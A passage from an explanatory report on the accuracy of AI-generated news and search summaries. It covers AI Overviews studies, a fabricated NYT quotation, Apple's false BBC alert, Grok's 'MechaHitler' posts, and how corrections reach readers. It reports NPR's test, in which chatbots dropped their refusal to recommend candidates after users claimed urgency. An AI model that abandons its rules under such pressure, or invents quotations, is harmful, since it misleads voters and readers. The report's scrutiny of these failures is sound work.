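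Over the same period, correct answers became harder to verify. Oumi couldn't use the linked pages to confirm 56 percent of the correct answers in February, up from 37 percent in October, according to The Decoder.

According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, that the benchmark contained errors, and that its questions didn't resemble what people search for. All three are fair criticisms of the exact percentages, but they explain the unverifiable answers less convincingly. Errors in the benchmark's answer key wouldn't remove evidence from a linked page, though an AI grader might overlook it.

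The third criticism matters most when people scale the result up. Search Engine Land multiplies the error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and gets tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes every search produces a summary. If summaries appeared on 13.7 percent of searches, the figure would be about 7 million an hour. Even that estimate is unreliable, because it applies an error rate from quiz questions to everything people search for.

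The 13.7 percent comes from the other measurement, which used real searches. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 summaries that appeared. A language model split them into separate claims and compared each with the pages that Google had cited:

| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims |
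|---|---|
| Supported, directly or in broader terms | 89.0% |
| Not mentioned on any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% |

About 11 percent of the claims lacked proper support. A typical summary contained 12 claims, and only 42 percent of summaries had support for every claim.

This is probably the best recent measurement of everyday search summaries, but it measures whether the cited sources support a claim, not whether the claim is true. Flaws in the method also account for some of the 11 percent. The researchers didn't collect text from social media or video sites, so they couldn't find support there. If those sites supported every claim marked unsupported in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3 percent. Weather summaries did badly because they use live data, and the cited page had often changed before the software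 read it.

Xu and colleagues therefore treat their result as a ceiling, but there is one reason to doubt that it is one. People checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with all 60 that had found a problem, but they thought 2 of the 40 that had found support were too generous. Forty verdicts are too few to rule out that 2 percent of all the accepted claims actually lacked support, in which case the true rate before the other corrections would be nearly 13 percent.

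Citing better sources wouldn't solve the problem, because a source's credibility had almost no relationship with whether the claims matched it. The cited sites were already more credible, on average, than the other results on the first page. The summaries were most faithful on health, at about 95 percent, which is reassuring because a wrong dose can hurt someone.

### How four faults got through

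Individual failures can show what a percentage can't, which is where in the process a check was missing.

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". He had not used the word in the speech. According to the editors' note that Willison (2026) reproduces, an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

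Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* notes that the newspaper's policy required staff to begin any use of generative AI with facts that journalists had vetted, and required editors to review the result. The reporter skipped the vetting, and the later editing didn't catch the error. An editor who sees a fluent quotation from a bureau chief has little reason to suspect software, so the reporter should have had to attach the transcript or recording. A text search would then have exposed the quotation, and would also have caught many of the invented quotations in Rosenbaum's book.

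In December 2024, an Apple feature that condensed several iPhone alerts into one showed some BBC News readers a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. The claim appeared under the BBC's name, though the BBC had never reported it. Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

No check at the BBC could have caught this, because the phone wrote the summary after the BBC's editors had approved and sent the original alerts. Apple couldn't have had people read summaries of private notifications on millions of phones either. Its remaining options were to test the feature on real news alerts before release and to compare each summary automatically with its source alerts. Whatever testing Apple did, it didn't stop the launch. A cautious company could have left news out of the first version,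 since a botched summary of a group chat does much less harm than a false report of a death.

In the third case, the content was offensive rather than misleading. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said an update to the code around the model had made Grok likely to echo extremist views in users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours.

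xAI lacked an effective screen for Grok's replies and a test of the update before release. Nobody could have read every reply in advance, but even a crude keyword list could have held any that mentioned Hitler for human review. After the posts appeared, xAI said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that any earlier screen was inadequate. Running the updated chatbot on a few thousand recent X posts before release would probably also have exposed the problem. The model itself hadn't changed, so a company that tests only new models would not have tested this update.

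In the last case, the editors didn't know the text was generated. The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news outlet, published an AI-written column under the name of an author who didn't exist. According to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept by the trade magazine Press Gazette, nobody suspected anything until the supposed author sent an invoice under another name. Wired magazine had caught a fake freelancer the same way a year earlier.

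The column might have passed a fact-check, because its main fault was the byline. A comparison of names revealed the problem, but only after publication. An editor could have made the same comparison earlier, or called the author.

### What this evidence leaves out

Tobitt's list is useful for learning how things go wrong, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing the total number of AI-assisted articles that newsrooms published, which no list of incidents includes. Ten incidents at a publisher that generates a million items a year would be a much better record than two at a publisher that generates 500.

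The count of incidents is also incomplete. With 24 reviewers, the hypothetical news service publishes 370 faulty summaries a day, or about 11,000 a month. If one of those becomes a news story, the public list of incidents will include it and omit the rest. The reported error will probably be a false quotation from a famous politician rather than a wrong score in a local football match, because more people check what famous politicians supposedly said.

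Lists of incidents also mix factual errors with breaches of editorial rules. The Australian website Crikey removed a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT for editing, which broke the site's rules. This counts as an incident even if the articles were accurate.

Outsiders can't see the faults that an audit catches. Suppose one publisher's model makes 1,000 errors a day and its checks stop 900, while another publisher's model makes 100 and the publisher has no checks. Outside testers will find 100 errors a day at both. They can compare what reaches readers, which is what readers care about, but they can't tell whether a publisher's audit works unless the publisher releases figures on what its checks stopped.

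The choice of questions limits outside tests too. More than half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports, because they searched for whatever was trending. NPR tried to provoke a failure. Its reporters asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York races. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, usually including a claim that the user was "in a hurry", all except Gemini listed candidates for at least some of the voters the reporters had invented.

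OpenAI objected that NPR's test wasn't representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice appeared in about one in 10,000 of its American conversations during one week in September. Both companies have a point about frequency, but NPR was testing whether the chatbots would keep refusing, and they stopped refusing when given an excuse that any impatient person might use. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time."

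Two people can also get different answers to the same question, so a tester with a fresh account sees only one version of the product. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers studying election answers told The New York Times it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

The companies could resolve much of this, because they have the real conversations. OpenAI has already run its graders on live traffic to check its forecasts. Outsiders can't, so they have to choose between writing their own realistic questions and relying on whatever the company decides to publish.

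### Correction after publication

Once an error is public, somebody has to notice it and report it to someone who can fix it. That person then has to confirm the error, change the published copy and, ideally, tell the people who saw the original.

A reader appears to have questioned the Poilievre quotation on social media the day after publication. The correction came on 1 May, 17 days after the article, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. Most of the delay was therefore between the reader's post and the newsroom's response, an interval that a publisher controls. A team that watched for such complaints and could pull a doubtful quotation the same day might have helped more here than another round of editing.

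Other delays varied widely. Grok's bad update lasted 16 hours, while Apple suspended its news summaries about a month after the BBC complained. Staff at The Washington Post found errors in its podcasts within two days. These times probably make detection look faster than it is, because they exclude errors that nobody has found yet.

There is little direct evidence on how many of the original readers see a correction to AI-generated text, but arithmetic suggests that late corrections reach few of them. Suppose an article's daily readership halves every day. A correction after one day is in time for half of the article's readers, and a correction after three days is in time for one in eight. After 17 days, fewer than one reader in 100,000 is still to come. Real articles keep some readers through search engines, so the drop is less extreme, but most readers of a news story will have read it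 long before day 17.

Early online readers have no reason to return to the article. The Times had also printed the quotation on page A7, and a note at the bottom of the web page doesn't correct the printed copies.

Publishers can't count on readers to discover errors themselves. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links in its answers. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Google's summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent. If a newspaper corrects its article, a person who read only the AI summary may never see the correction.

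Errors in private answers are the hardest to correct. When Claude gave a voter registration deadline that was later than the real one, there was no shared page where a correction could be posted. Anthropic could improve later answers, but a voter who had already relied on the wrong date would learn of the mistake only if the company found the conversation and contacted them.

Some products can deliver a correction to the people who received the error. A service that sends news alerts can send a correction to the same phones, and a personalised podcast can open the next episode with one. A chatbot with user accounts could flag an old answer when the person returns. All of this depends on a record of which version each person received, which the publisher has to start keeping before anything goes wrong. The publisher also has to act quickly, because a voter can't use a corrected registration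 deadline once it has passed.
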